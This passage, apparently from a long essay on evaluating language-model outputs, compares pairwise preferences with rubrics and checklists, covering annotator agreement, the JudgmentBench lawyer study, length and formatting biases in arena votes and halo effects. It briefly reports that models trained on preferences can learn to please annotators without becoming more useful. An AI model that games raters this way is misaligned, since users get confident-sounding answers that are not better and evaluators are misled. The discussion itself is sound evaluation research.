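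In an extreme example from *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when models should use what they remember about a user, two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. But kappa was exactly 0, because two people accepting pairs at those rates would agree 99.5% of the time by chance. The annotators may both have been careful, but with only one rejection there is no way to tell whether they would recognise the same bad pairs. Similarly, when Baumartz and colleagues had raters judge whether students had seriously attempted the question about pilots' pay, the raters were unanimous on 93% of the answers, yet alpha was only 0.15.

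| Judgment | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos and colleagues, exam items | 94.5% | about 69% | 0.82 |
| Borgohain and Mariathas, medical items | about 78% | about 65% | about 0.37 |
| Lv and colleagues, preferences between reports | 71.4% | about 50% | 0.43 |
| *PairPref*, acceptance of pairs | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0 |

Kappa doesn't make these studies fully comparable either, because it also depends on how common each label is. Suppose two annotators each have a 90% chance of answering any item correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of cases regardless of how many responses meet the item. If half of the responses meet it, their kappa is 0.64. If 77% do, it falls to 0.56, and if 95% do, it falls to 0.25. Kappa falls even though the annotators are equally accurate each time, because more agreement is expected by chance when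 one label is common.

HealthBench's lower kappa is therefore weak evidence that its physicians were less reliable than the experts who compared reports. The experts were also choosing between two good reports, while many HealthBench cases were clear passes. The experts would probably have agreed more often if the pairs had been more obvious. The physicians judged whether a response met one item, which doesn't establish whether it was better than another response.

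### What a fair comparison requires

To compare agreement fairly, both methods need to produce the same kind of result from the same responses. Researchers could take several hundred pairs of responses and randomly assign similar annotators either to state a preference within each pair or to complete a checklist for each response. They could then convert each pair's checklist scores into a preference and use the same measure of agreement for both methods. Using separate groups would prevent the order effects in the experiment by Qin and colleagues. If the same people must use both methods, half should start with each, and everyone should have a long gap before switching.

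In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues used part of this design. Separate groups of five people judged the same eight texts from four models, using yes-or-no criteria, pairwise choices or ratings. The three methods' rankings of the texts correlated strongly, and GPT-4 came first overall with each. But similar average rankings don't show how often people within a group agreed, and five people per group is too few to measure a modest difference.

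Casu and colleagues found that in most disagreements over preferences, one annotator called a tie and the other chose a response, so allowing ties in one method but not the other would distort the comparison. Forcing a choice in the preference task doesn't solve this by itself, because two responses can still get equal checklist scores. Researchers could let annotators call ties in the preference task and report separately how often two annotators agreed, how often only one had a tie, and how often they favoured opposite responses.

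The sample also has to be large enough. If two annotators judge 200 pairs and agree on 71.4% of them, the margin of error on a kappa of 0.43 is about 0.13 in either direction, so a difference like the one between 0.37 and 0.43 could easily be chance. Detecting it with any confidence would take well over a thousand pairs per method. Having some annotators repeat their judgments after a few weeks would show how much of the disagreement comes from people contradicting themselves.

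The comparison should also include more than one checklist per prompt. Whoever writes a shared checklist decides what matters for everyone who uses it, which removes a source of disagreement that remains when annotators state preferences. When the business-school annotators studied by Patel and colleagues each applied their own checklist, their scores diverged widely. A fair test would have several people write checklists independently, have different annotators apply each one, and count disagreements between annotators using different checklists as well as between those using the same one.

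## The same lawyers using both methods

In *JudgmentBench*, 51 practising US lawyers judged responses to a shared set of 30 legal tasks, both by comparing them in pairs and by scoring them with expert-written rubrics. The main result was that pairwise comparison recovered the intended order of quality far better, and each judgment took less than half as long. But the better responses were nearly always longer too, and when Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths, the lawyers stopped preferring the better responses.

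The tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey built to resemble work at large commercial firms. Sixteen concern transactions, such as making an indemnification clause more favourable to a client. The other 14 concern litigation, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a client facing a lawsuit. Each task has its own rubric, with between 2 and 26 items. Eleven of the lawyers worked at two large firms and took part through their firms' pro bono programmes. A data company, Snorkel AI, recruited and paid the other 40. The lawyers had between 3 and 35 years of experience, with a median of 10.

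Each lawyer received the tasks in random order, with three responses per task, and alternated between the two methods. A lawyer who started with rubrics scored all three responses to the first task, then chose the better response in each of the three possible pairs for the second. Lawyers could skip a task outside their field, but they then had to use the same method on the next one, so nobody could avoid the method they disliked. In the pairwise comparisons, lawyers could not declare a tie and were told to choose even when it felt like tossing a coin.

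The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences, but no lawyer used both methods on the same task. This prevented the order effects that complicate the experiment by Qin and colleagues. It also means that the study compares different lawyers on each task, so it can't show how often one lawyer's rubric scores contradict her own preferences.

### Setting the quality in advance

Neither method can serve as the standard for the other, so the researchers needed an independent ranking of the responses by quality. A panel of senior lawyers couldn't have supplied one, because the panel would also have had to compare or score the responses. Court results would be a poor guide too, because the facts or the law can decide a case regardless of how good the brief is.

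Yang and colleagues therefore tried to control the quality of each response when it was written. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write every response, with an instruction to make its analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance all "excellent", all "good" or all "intermediate". A method does well in this study if it ranks the excellent responses first and the intermediate ones last.

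These labels record the quality level the researchers asked the model for, which may differ from the quality of what it wrote. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience reviewed several ways of creating differences and judged this one realistic for the work of junior lawyers. GPT-5.4 then compared responses from neighbouring levels. It chose the excellent response over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one over the intermediate one in 67. Some other approaches, such as using models of different sizes, gave up to 90% agreement, but the researchers wanted differences that weren't too obvious. As a result, some "good" responses were probably better than the "excellent" ones they were paired with, so even a perfect judge might not have matched every label.

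The model wrote 50 responses per task at each level, and each lawyer saw a random one from each level. One unusually good or bad response therefore had little influence on the results.

### What the lawyers recovered

The November 2026 version of the paper gives these results:

| Measure | Pairwise preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
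| Correct order in single comparisons | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

To calculate the rank correlation, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgments on each task. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the preferences and averaged the rubric totals at each level, so each method produced one ranking of the three levels. The correlation is 1 if the ranking is correct, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the ranking is reversed. Random rankings would average 0. The difference between the two methods was 0.758 (95% confidence interval 0.494 to 1.021).

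The pooled preferences ranked excellent above intermediate on 29 of the 30 tasks, good above intermediate on 28, and excellent above good on 25. The corresponding counts for the rubrics were 17, 18 and 16, where chance would give about 15.

The second measure counts, without any pooling, how often a lawyer preferred the response from the higher level or gave it the higher rubric total, with tied totals counting as half. Preferences still did better, but by only 12.7 percentage points, with an interval from 6.7 to 18.6.

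Each time covers one judgment, either choosing between two responses or scoring one. Three responses take three judgments with either method, so preferences were clearly faster here. The lawyers probably didn't read everything closely. In half of the pairs, the longer response had at least 595 more words, which alone would take over two minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Some of the speed is also because a lawyer has already read all three responses by the time she reaches the third pair.

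### How 67% becomes 0.908

A lawyer who is right two times out of three isn't much of a guide, but a panel of such lawyers can be a very good one. The 1,530 preferences cover 90 combinations of a task and two quality levels, or 17 judgments each. The majority is right if at least nine of the 17 are right. If each judgment is independent and has a 66.9% chance of being correct, the probability is:

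**P(majority correct) = Σ C(17, k) × 0.669ᵏ × 0.331¹⁷⁻ᵏ, for k from 9 to 17 ≈ 0.93**

The pooled preferences were in fact correct for 82 of the 90 combinations, or 91%. The assumption that judgments are independent also seems reasonable. Two independent judges who are each right 66.9% of the time would agree in 0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7% of cases, and two lawyers judging the same levels on the same task agreed in 55.3%.

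The 0.908 therefore describes a panel of about 17 lawyers. A developer who asks one lawyer to choose between two responses should expect something closer to 67%. The panel's members also mostly saw different responses from each level, so their votes show which instruction produced better responses on average but are much weaker evidence about any particular pair.

If each judgment is right 54.2% of the time, the same arithmetic gives a correct majority only 64% of the time. Adding more lawyers would fix this if the rubric for every task slightly favored the better response and the lawyers' mistakes hid it. But the 54.2% is an average, and on some tasks the rubric may favor the worse response.

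Suppose a rubric for a contract summary gives one point each for naming the parties, the term and the liability cap, and subtracts one for irrelevant material. Responses at all three levels contain the three facts, but the excellent ones discuss more side issues, so they lose a point for irrelevance in 20% of cases, compared with 10% for the intermediate ones. The excellent responses average 2.8 points and the intermediate ones 2.9. A small panel might rank the two levels correctly by luck, but a thousand careful lawyers would almost always rank them wrongly, because adding lawyers only makes the averages more precise.

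Preferences can fail in the same way. If most lawyers prefer the worse response, a larger panel will be more certain of the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues point out that rubrics have an additional source of shared error. Everyone who scores a task answers the same items, so if those items miss what distinguishes the responses, none of the scores will reflect it.

### Reversing the lengths

The most serious doubt about the result is that lawyers could have chosen correctly just by preferring longer responses, without judging the legal content. An excellent response was typically about twice as long as an intermediate one, and someone who always picked the longer response would have been right in 99.3% of the original comparisons.

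The lawyers did more than pick the longer response, because doing that every time would have matched the intended order far more often than their 66.9%. The timing also suggests this. Their preferences matched the intended order in 64.9% of evaluations faster than the median and 70.8% of slower ones. Choosing by length is quick, so if hurried lawyers had relied on it, the faster evaluations should have had the higher rate.

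To test the effect directly, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers and gave them pairs they had judged before, with one change. The excellent response stayed the same, but the model rewrote the weaker one to be longer than it by about as much as it had previously been shorter. If the excellent response had 1,500 words and the intermediate one 900, the new intermediate response had a target of 2 × 1,500 − 900 = 2,100 words. The model kept the instruction to write at the lower level of quality. The lawyers completed 300 of these comparisons:

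| Comparison | Judgments | Excellent response wins, original lengths | Excellent response wins, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent or intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent or good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points, with an interval from 11.3 to 41.1. The lawyers now chose the supposedly weaker response more often than the excellent one.

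Yang and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how much of the original preference depended on length. They split the excellent response's advantage over 50% into a part that comes from length, *L*, and a part that comes from everything else, *Q*. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of *L* and leaves *Q* alone:

**win rate before = 50 + Q + L**

**win rate after = 50 + Q − L**

*L* is half the difference between the two win rates, or 13.3 points. *Q* is their average minus 50, or 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points, or about 66%. The estimate is rough because only 12 lawyers took part. The confidence interval for the share not explained by length runs from 5.8% to 56.5%.

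The estimate also assumes that being longer helped the excellent response as much as being shorter hurt it. The two win rates determine only the sum of those effects, about 26.6 points. If being longer added 18 points and being shorter subtracted 8.6, length would explain 89% of the original advantage. If being longer added only 8 and being shorter subtracted 18.6, length would explain 39%. The effects may well differ, since a lawyer who welcomes an increase from 900 words to 1,500 may be less pleased by a further increase to 2,100.

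Under the model, lawyers would choose the excellent response 57.0% of the time if the lengths were balanced. Seventeen independent judgments at that rate would produce a correct majority in about 72% of cases, compared with 93% at the original rate. The 57.0% is also close to the rubrics' 54.2%, but this doesn't show which method is better when lengths are balanced, because the follow-up tested only preferences and had no comparisons between good and intermediate responses. Rubric scores might also have changed if lawyers had scored the longer versions, since a longer response has more room for the points in a rubric.

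Favouring longer responses isn't necessarily a mistake. Completeness was one of the six qualities, and a response needs more words to cover more exceptions and competing interpretations. The original instruction told the model to be concise and not to pad, so much of the extra text may have been useful analysis. Asking for 2,100 words may also have led the model to add analysis that a good lawyer would want. If so, the lawyers were right to prefer the new responses, and part of the 66% reflects real quality. The experiment can't show whether the lawyers were rewarding useful analysis or padding, because rewriting changed the content along with the length.

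The size of the difference in length had surprisingly little effect on how often lawyers chose the better response. In the original comparisons, they chose it 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference and 65.7% of the time in the quarter with the largest. They may have responded more to which response was longer than to how much longer it was.

### Why the rubrics did so badly

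The rubrics recovered so little of the intended order mainly because their items rarely distinguished the responses. Yang and colleagues compared the points that responses from different levels received on the same item, leaving out penalties. About three-quarters of these comparisons were ties. Excellent responses got more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of their comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

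The rubric totals spanned the whole range, so the rubrics did separate responses, but mostly on things unrelated to the intended quality. Penalties weren't the main problem. When the researchers removed them, the rubrics ranked excellent responses above intermediate ones on 19 tasks instead of 17, and above good ones on 16, as before.

Many items probably checked whether a response made a point, while the levels differed more in how well it made the point. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 items from five of the rubrics. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to match 67 of these items to one of the six qualities each, and checked its work. Most of the 67 concerned completeness. A response could therefore improve a great deal in judgment or nuance without meeting any more items. Similarly, the hotel checklist has no item for Response A's monotony.

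Better rubrics might have performed much better. Each task had only one rubric, and Sebastian Nagl objects in *SoK* that nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers. The study shows that experienced lawyers can write and review a rubric that doesn't capture a difference other lawyers notice. It can't show how often that happens, or whether a rubric written with the six qualities in mind would have captured the difference.

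Nagl also objects that the six qualities all rose and fell together. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and he says rubrics capture this difference. One memo might cover every problem in a contract but explain them badly, while another explains two of them beautifully and misses a third. A lawyer with a rubric would have to look for the third problem, but one choosing between the memos might prefer the second for its writing.

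Yang and colleagues tested part of this objection with mixed responses. They generated responses with six settings, each scored 1 for intermediate, 2 for good or 3 for excellent, that averaged either 1.5 or 2.5. The better response could therefore be worse on some qualities. GPT-5.4 judged 1,500 pairs and picked the better response 58% of the time by preference and 45% by rubric. This 13-point gap was only three points smaller than the gap for neighbouring levels in the original design, and the change could easily be due to chance. However, no lawyers judged the mixed responses, and the better response still had a higher average, while the memos Nagl has in mind might have equal averages and very different faults.

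There is another reason to doubt that the intended order was always the right one. The most experienced lawyers recovered it least often:

| Experience | Lawyers | Correct by preference | Correct by rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 years | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4–7 years | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8–11 years | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12–15 years | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16–19 years | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
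| 20 years or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

If the labels matched real legal quality, senior lawyers should do at least as well as junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers value brevity more, or took less care over an unpaid or modestly paid task. With 3 to 15 people in a group, one or two unusual lawyers could also produce much of the pattern. But the table fits poorly with the idea that preferences worked because experts sense qualities they can't put into words. Seven lawyers with at least 20 years' practice should be good at sensing such qualities, yet their preferences were barely better than chance.

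### How far the lawyers agreed

The study has too few overlapping preference judgments to show which method produced more agreement between lawyers. Two lawyers working on the same task at the same level had a 1 in 50 chance of scoring the same response, but only a 1 in 2,500 chance of comparing the same pair, because both responses had to match. The data therefore contain 206 cases of overlap for rubrics and only three for preferences. Agreement on the rubric scores was moderate, at 0.442 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

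For preferences, the researchers measured agreement about levels instead. A lawyer's choice between, for example, an excellent and a good response matched the majority of the other lawyers on that task 66.2% of the time. This figure can't be compared with the 0.442 because the lawyers had seen different responses and the figures use different scales. But it shows that the overall result didn't depend on a few people, and leaving out any one lawyer moved the 66.9% by less than one percentage point.

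Using two or three responses per level instead of 50 would have given the researchers plenty of overlap for measuring agreement, but their conclusions about quality would have depended more on the peculiarities of a few responses.

### Model graders

Eight language models judged the same material, and all eight matched the intended order more often by preference than by rubric. GPT-5.4 matched it in 59.9% of comparisons by preference and 42.7% by rubric, and Claude Opus 4.8 matched it in 89.0% and 46.5%. Claude's 89.0% may not mean that it judges legal work better than the lawyers did, because a grader that always picked the longer response would have scored 99.3%.

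GPT-5.4's rubric scores were worse than guessing because of the penalties. On average, it gave intermediate, good and excellent responses 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, which is the right order, but it also deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. The rubrics deduct points for every instance of a fault, so a longer response can lose more points. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 scored the excellent response above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Anyone who writes a rubric with penalties per instance should check whether those penalties mostly punish length.

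### What other researchers found in the data

Yang and colleagues published the responses and the lawyers' judgments, and two other teams have since used the item-by-item rubric answers. In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) tested three automatic judges on 17,365 of the lawyers' yes-or-no answers and 2,782 penalty counts. For each item, they checked whether a judge ranked the responses to a task in the same order as the lawyers' answers did. The average correlation was at most 0.068, close to what guessing would produce. On news summaries, the same judges reached between 0.43 and 0.54.

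The judges may be poor at legal work. But the lawyers' answers are also hard to match, because different lawyers usually graded the two responses to a task. If one response was marked as meeting a checklist item and the other wasn't, that might be because the second lawyer was stricter.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, tried to improve the rubrics by removing items that judges answered inconsistently. They estimated how often a panel of judges would agree unanimously on each item and kept the items with an estimate of at least 80%. Agreement between the panel's majority answers and the human labels rose from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. In a separate analysis, average rubric scores rose from the intermediate level to the excellent one, but within individual tasks the scores followed that order only weakly. Their statistical model could tell apart the responses in only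 9.81% of pairs.

Removing ambiguous items makes the remaining answers more consistent, but it can't add missing questions about judgment or nuance. Neither team wrote new rubrics for the 30 tasks. Having lawyers apply new rubrics to the published responses, including the lengthened ones, would show whether the problem was these particular rubrics or the method.

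## What each method misses or mismeasures

When Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths of legal responses, lawyers stopped preferring the better ones. Voters on public websites also tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted responses, and people choosing between two responses often miss factual errors. A checklist makes annotators look for particular things, but it omits whatever its author didn't think of, and an annotator's general impression of the response can still influence each answer.

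### Length, formatting and citations

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed 12,652 votes from a public site where people compare models that search the web before answering. They added response features to a Bradley–Terry model, so that it estimated a coefficient for each feature as well as each language model's strength. The coefficient for length was 0.334, which means that a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one should win about 58% of the time. For simple factual questions, the coefficient was less than half as large.

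The researchers also had a language model check, for about 800 conversations, whether the cited pages supported the claims attached to them. Voters favoured responses with more supporting citations (0.285), but favoured those with more irrelevant citations almost as much (0.273). Most voters probably saw the citations without opening them.

Formatting shows a similar pattern on Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 French votes. After controlling for length and language, a response with one standard deviation more bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning, and a longer one had 8.3% higher odds. In an otherwise even match, that means winning about 52.6% and 52.0% of the time. The individual figures are uncertain because longer responses also tend to have more bold text and lists. Without length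 and language in the model, the figure for bold text was 20.4%.

### Errors that annotators overlook

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowd workers rated responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked, while another group answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error in the same responses. Refusals to answer lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misreadings of the user's request lowered it much less. These were overall ratings of 2023 models, so they are only indirect evidence about pairwise preferences.

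*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analyzed pairwise votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4-Turbo labeled each response for 29 properties, including minor, moderate and severe errors, and the paper estimated how much each property affected the vote. All else equal, people chose the response with fewer severe errors 62.9% of the time, compared with 52.5% for moderate errors and 49.0% for minor ones, so minor errors made no difference. When GPT-4-Turbo acted as the judge, it chose the response with fewer severe errors 76.2% of the time. This comparison favors GPT-4-Turbo because it also labeled the errors, and people may have disagreed with it about which ones were severe.

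Planting the errors avoids this problem. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers took pairs of long factual responses and put one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one response in each pair. Three annotators judged every pair. They called 18% of the comparisons ties and preferred the response without planted errors in 76.8% of the rest. Overall, they chose the more accurate response in about 63% of judgments and the one with planted errors in about 19%.

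Some of the correct choices must have been luck. If annotators who missed the errors chose at random, and *n* is the share of untied comparisons in which they noticed one, then

**n + (1 − n)/2 = 0.768, so n ≈ 0.54**

On that assumption, evaluators noticed the errors only slightly more than half the time. With a checklist item such as "Are all the dates correct?", they would at least know to check the dates, though they would still have to find out the correct ones.

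### Whether style controls help

The usual remedy is to estimate how much style affects votes and then rank the models without that part. The calculation adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

**log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + Σ (weight of feature × difference in feature)**

Suppose System X beats System Y in 60% of votes, a log-odds of 0.405, and X's responses are one standard deviation longer and have one standard deviation more bold text. With the Compar:IA weights, those differences account for 0.080 + 0.104 = 0.184 of the log-odds. That leaves 0.221, so the adjusted win rate is about 55.5%.

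Such adjustments can change a ranking a lot. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that adjusted rankings track ability better, though many people would find the new order more believable. They compared their own rankings with seven benchmarks that don't depend on votes. The correlation was slightly lower on all seven after adjusting for formatting, although the differences were small enough to be chance. On the broadest benchmark, it fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language.

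Better models may write longer and better-organised responses, in which case the adjustment takes away credit they deserve. The votes can't show how often this happens, so it makes sense to publish both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend.

### Whether experts do better

Researchers judging answers about scientific literature seem harder to impress. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, collected 20,832 votes from researchers and ran a similar analysis to the one in *Search Arena*:

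| Feature of the response | Search Arena, general public | SciArena, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More supporting citations | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | 0.273 | −0.154 |

The last SciArena figure also covers citations that contradict the claim. Expertise probably explains part of the contrast, but the two sites differ in other ways. SciArena strips out bold text and bullet points and gives both models the same retrieved passages, so their responses have less room to differ superficially. However, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports similar findings. In two collections of votes on research questions, one of them SciArena, people preferred more varied sources but fewer citations overall. In the non-SciArena collection, they also penalised citations that didn't match the reference list.

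Evidence from medicine is less reassuring. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 preferences from more than 736 clinicians, who also scored responses from −2 to 2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. The model that clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing score for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings. Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked eleventh in preference among the twelve models listed, received one in 6.8%.

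The models answered different cases, so the results don't establish that clinicians prefer unsafe responses. A model that gets harder cases will fail more often, but it won't necessarily lose more comparisons, because its opponent answers the same case each time. This alone could make the failure and preference rankings differ. The paper also gives inconsistent correlations between preference and harmlessness failures. A chart reports −0.61, but the table gives about −0.06, which is almost no relationship.

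Comparing scores within each pair is a better test, because both responses address the same case. Elhassan and colleagues found that "surface" features, which they defined to include completeness as well as length and clarity, explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did. But a response about chest pain that leaves out when to call an ambulance is incomplete, and a clinician who rejects it for that reason is making a judgment about safety.

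### Bias or taste

Some apparent biases may be reasonable preferences. Headings help people find an instruction in a long response, and a fuller answer is often more useful. On Compar:IA, length was much more strongly associated with winning among short responses (44.6% higher odds) than among long ones (6.3%), as you would expect if voters wanted enough information and cared less about length once they had it.

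*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by having a model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. On average, they slightly disliked the exaggerated features, which included padding, jargon and vagueness. Lists were an exception. Reward models strongly favoured them, and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs.

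If people don't like padding, then at least some of their preference for longer responses elsewhere is a preference for content. But padding in real responses is often harder to spot than padding that a model has added on purpose, and annotators in a hurry may mistake it for thoroughness.

Whether taste belongs in the score depends on what the score is for. The developer of a chat assistant has good reason to want responses that people enjoy reading, but this should matter much less to a hospital choosing a model to check drug doses. Training on taste is riskier than including it in a score, because a model can learn to please annotators without becoming more useful. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this in Llama 2, whose responses were more assertive than those of other models with similar quality ratings.

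### Why results from model judges may not apply

Scoring responses separately may avoid some of these biases, since the annotator never sees a more polished alternative. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four open models as judges. They took responses that a judge had rejected and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. The judge switched to the altered response in about 35% of cases when it compared pairs, and in 9% when it scored each response from 1 to 7.

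The scores have that robustness partly because they rarely distinguish similar responses. On pairs that the researchers designed to be equally good, separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while direct comparisons tied in 2% to 7%. The scores were ratings, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about checklists.

People may behave differently from model judges. When Bharadwaj and colleagues made responses more flattering, model judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. But a confident tone can also mislead people who judge responses item by item. Hosking and colleagues told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowd workers a typical checklist question, whether each response contained a factual error. Compared with the researchers' own careful labels, the workers missed more errors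 in the authoritative responses.

### Qualities nobody listed

Royce Sadler, an education researcher, makes the classic case against checklists in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009). Any list of criteria is selected from a much larger pool and may omit the quality that matters most in a particular piece of work. A teacher who notices such a quality has to ignore it or stretch a listed criterion to cover it. Teachers also find that work they consider brilliant gets a middling total, or that mediocre work scores well on every criterion. For Sadler, these mismatches show that the criteria have failed to capture how good the work is.

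A defender of checklists could argue instead that when the total and the teacher's impression conflict, the impression may be wrong, perhaps because the essay was long or confidently written. Both sides need outside evidence of quality, such as whether readers could use the essay or whether its claims were true, because the mismatch alone doesn't show which judgment is wrong.

A guide for scoring separate qualities can easily leave something out, even when its writers have an overall scoring guide to work from. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of student essays with two sets of scores. The guide for overall scores mentions awareness of the audience, but the later guide for separate qualities doesn't. The later guide also scores writing conventions, which the overall guide tells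 raters to ignore. An essay could therefore gain under one guide and lose under the other even if every rater applied both perfectly.

A response can also satisfy the wording of an item without serving its purpose. Suppose the hotel checklist includes the item "Does each review give a specific reason for the guest's opinion?" Response A could pass if its first review read "The room was good because it was clean" and the other nine followed the same pattern. The reviews would still be dull, and the checklist's author would have to write another item to specify why.

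Adding up checklist items also misses how the parts of a response depend on one another. A legal memo could pass three sensible items by citing the right statute, describing its exceptions and stating a clear conclusion, yet be useless because the conclusion doesn't follow from the statute. An item about whether the reasoning holds together would help, but it requires the same broad judgment that the checklist was supposed to break up.

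### What a rubric rewarded in Korean essays

Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, show how a total can conceal what a rubric rewards. Three undergraduates studying Korean language and literature scored 24 essays by four models and six by school students. Their rubric had 16 items worth 100 points in all. The models averaged 71.79 points and the students 53.44, a difference of 18.35. The items contributed to it as follows:

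| Items | Contribution to the models' lead |
|---|---|
| Spelling and other written norms | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | +3.47 |
| Ten other items on which models led | +15.21 |
| Creativity of content | −3.06 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | −1.18 |
| Creativity of expression | −0.75 |
| Avoiding repeated words | −0.06 |

Park and Han emphasise that spelling and register account for 44.7% of the difference between the models' and students' scores. That percentage is so high partly because the students scored higher on some other items, which reduces the total difference. Spelling and register supplied 35% of the 23.40 points that the models gained on the items where they led. Without these two items, the models would still lead by about 10 points. The rubric rewards formal correctness, but that isn't the only reason the models won.

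The students' lead on creativity is also uncertain. The readers agreed little on creativity and natural phrasing, with coefficients between 0.09 and 0.19 for a single reader. They had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed the source of each new essay while scoring it. There were only six student essays, two from each level of school, so one unusually good or bad writer could change the result.

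### The halo effect

Annotators filling out a checklist may form an impression of the whole response and let it affect every answer, which psychologists call the halo effect. Their answers are then not the separate pieces of evidence that a checklist is supposed to produce. Hosking and colleagues detected the effect by showing crowd workers some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. The workers should have marked these as irrelevant, but the mismatch had no bearing on whether they were factually correct or contradicted themselves. The workers nevertheless reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched responses.

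The workers didn't report more repetition, refusals or formatting errors, perhaps because these are easy to see. The halo effect is therefore likely to be worst for items that take effort to check. If an annotator dislikes a response and assumes that its facts are wrong, the checklist will record one impression as two findings. Some workers may also have misunderstood what a factual error was, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

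Training and precise instructions should reduce the problem. Developers can also give different checklist items to different annotators. An annotator who answers only the question about dates has less reason to form a view of the whole response, but may also miss an error that depends on another part of it.

### What can fill the gaps

The simplest way to catch unlisted qualities is an open-ended item, such as "Does the response have a serious fault or an unusual strength that no other item covers?" Annotators should describe what they found, because a Yes alone would be hard to interpret. They will probably agree less on this item than on the others, since each must decide what counts. Researchers should leave the item out of the total score and use the comments to revise the checklist.

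Revising a checklist works well when several people notice the same omission, as the evidence on criteria drift suggests they often will, but it can't help with a fault that nobody notices.

An overall rating collected alongside the checklist can reveal a gap in the checklist even when annotators can't describe it. If responses often meet every item and still get 2 out of 5, something is missing from the list or is distorting the ratings. Someone has to read a sample of those responses to find out which. The rating is no more trustworthy than any other general impression, so it shouldn't automatically overrule the items.

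### Evidence from student essays

Education researchers have compared similar methods for much longer. In *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring* (2016), Steedle and Ferrara had judges compare student essays from two writing tasks, then checked the resulting scores against rubric scores. The two sets of scores agreed about as well as two professional scorers would be expected to. The comparison scores also correlated slightly more strongly with a multiple-choice writing test, which is modest evidence that they measured writing ability at least as well as rubric scores did. About nine judgments per essay were enough for a reliability above 0.80.

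Sims, Cox and colleagues (2020) ran a similar comparison on essays by people learning English, with novice and experienced raters. They found that comparative judgment could be as reliable as rubric scoring. Both studies used rubrics that described levels of quality instead of listing yes-or-no questions, so the results favour comparisons over graded scales more clearly than over checklists.

*Comparative Judgement as a Research Tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on how many comparisons to collect. It reanalysed 101 sets of comparative judgments from several fields and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough for a reliable scale. The analysis did not cover validity.

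Ten judgments may also be too few for language models. Essays from a whole school year range from very weak to excellent, which makes many comparisons easy. Two leading models may differ only slightly, so ranking their responses will take more judgments. Developers can also train a model on thousands of preferences, including any that reward length or confidence, whereas students have little chance to adapt their writing to a panel of judges.

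Comparisons may still have an advantage for qualities that people can recognise more easily than define. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts judged paintings, and the advantage of comparisons over ratings tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

### Evidence from clinical examinations

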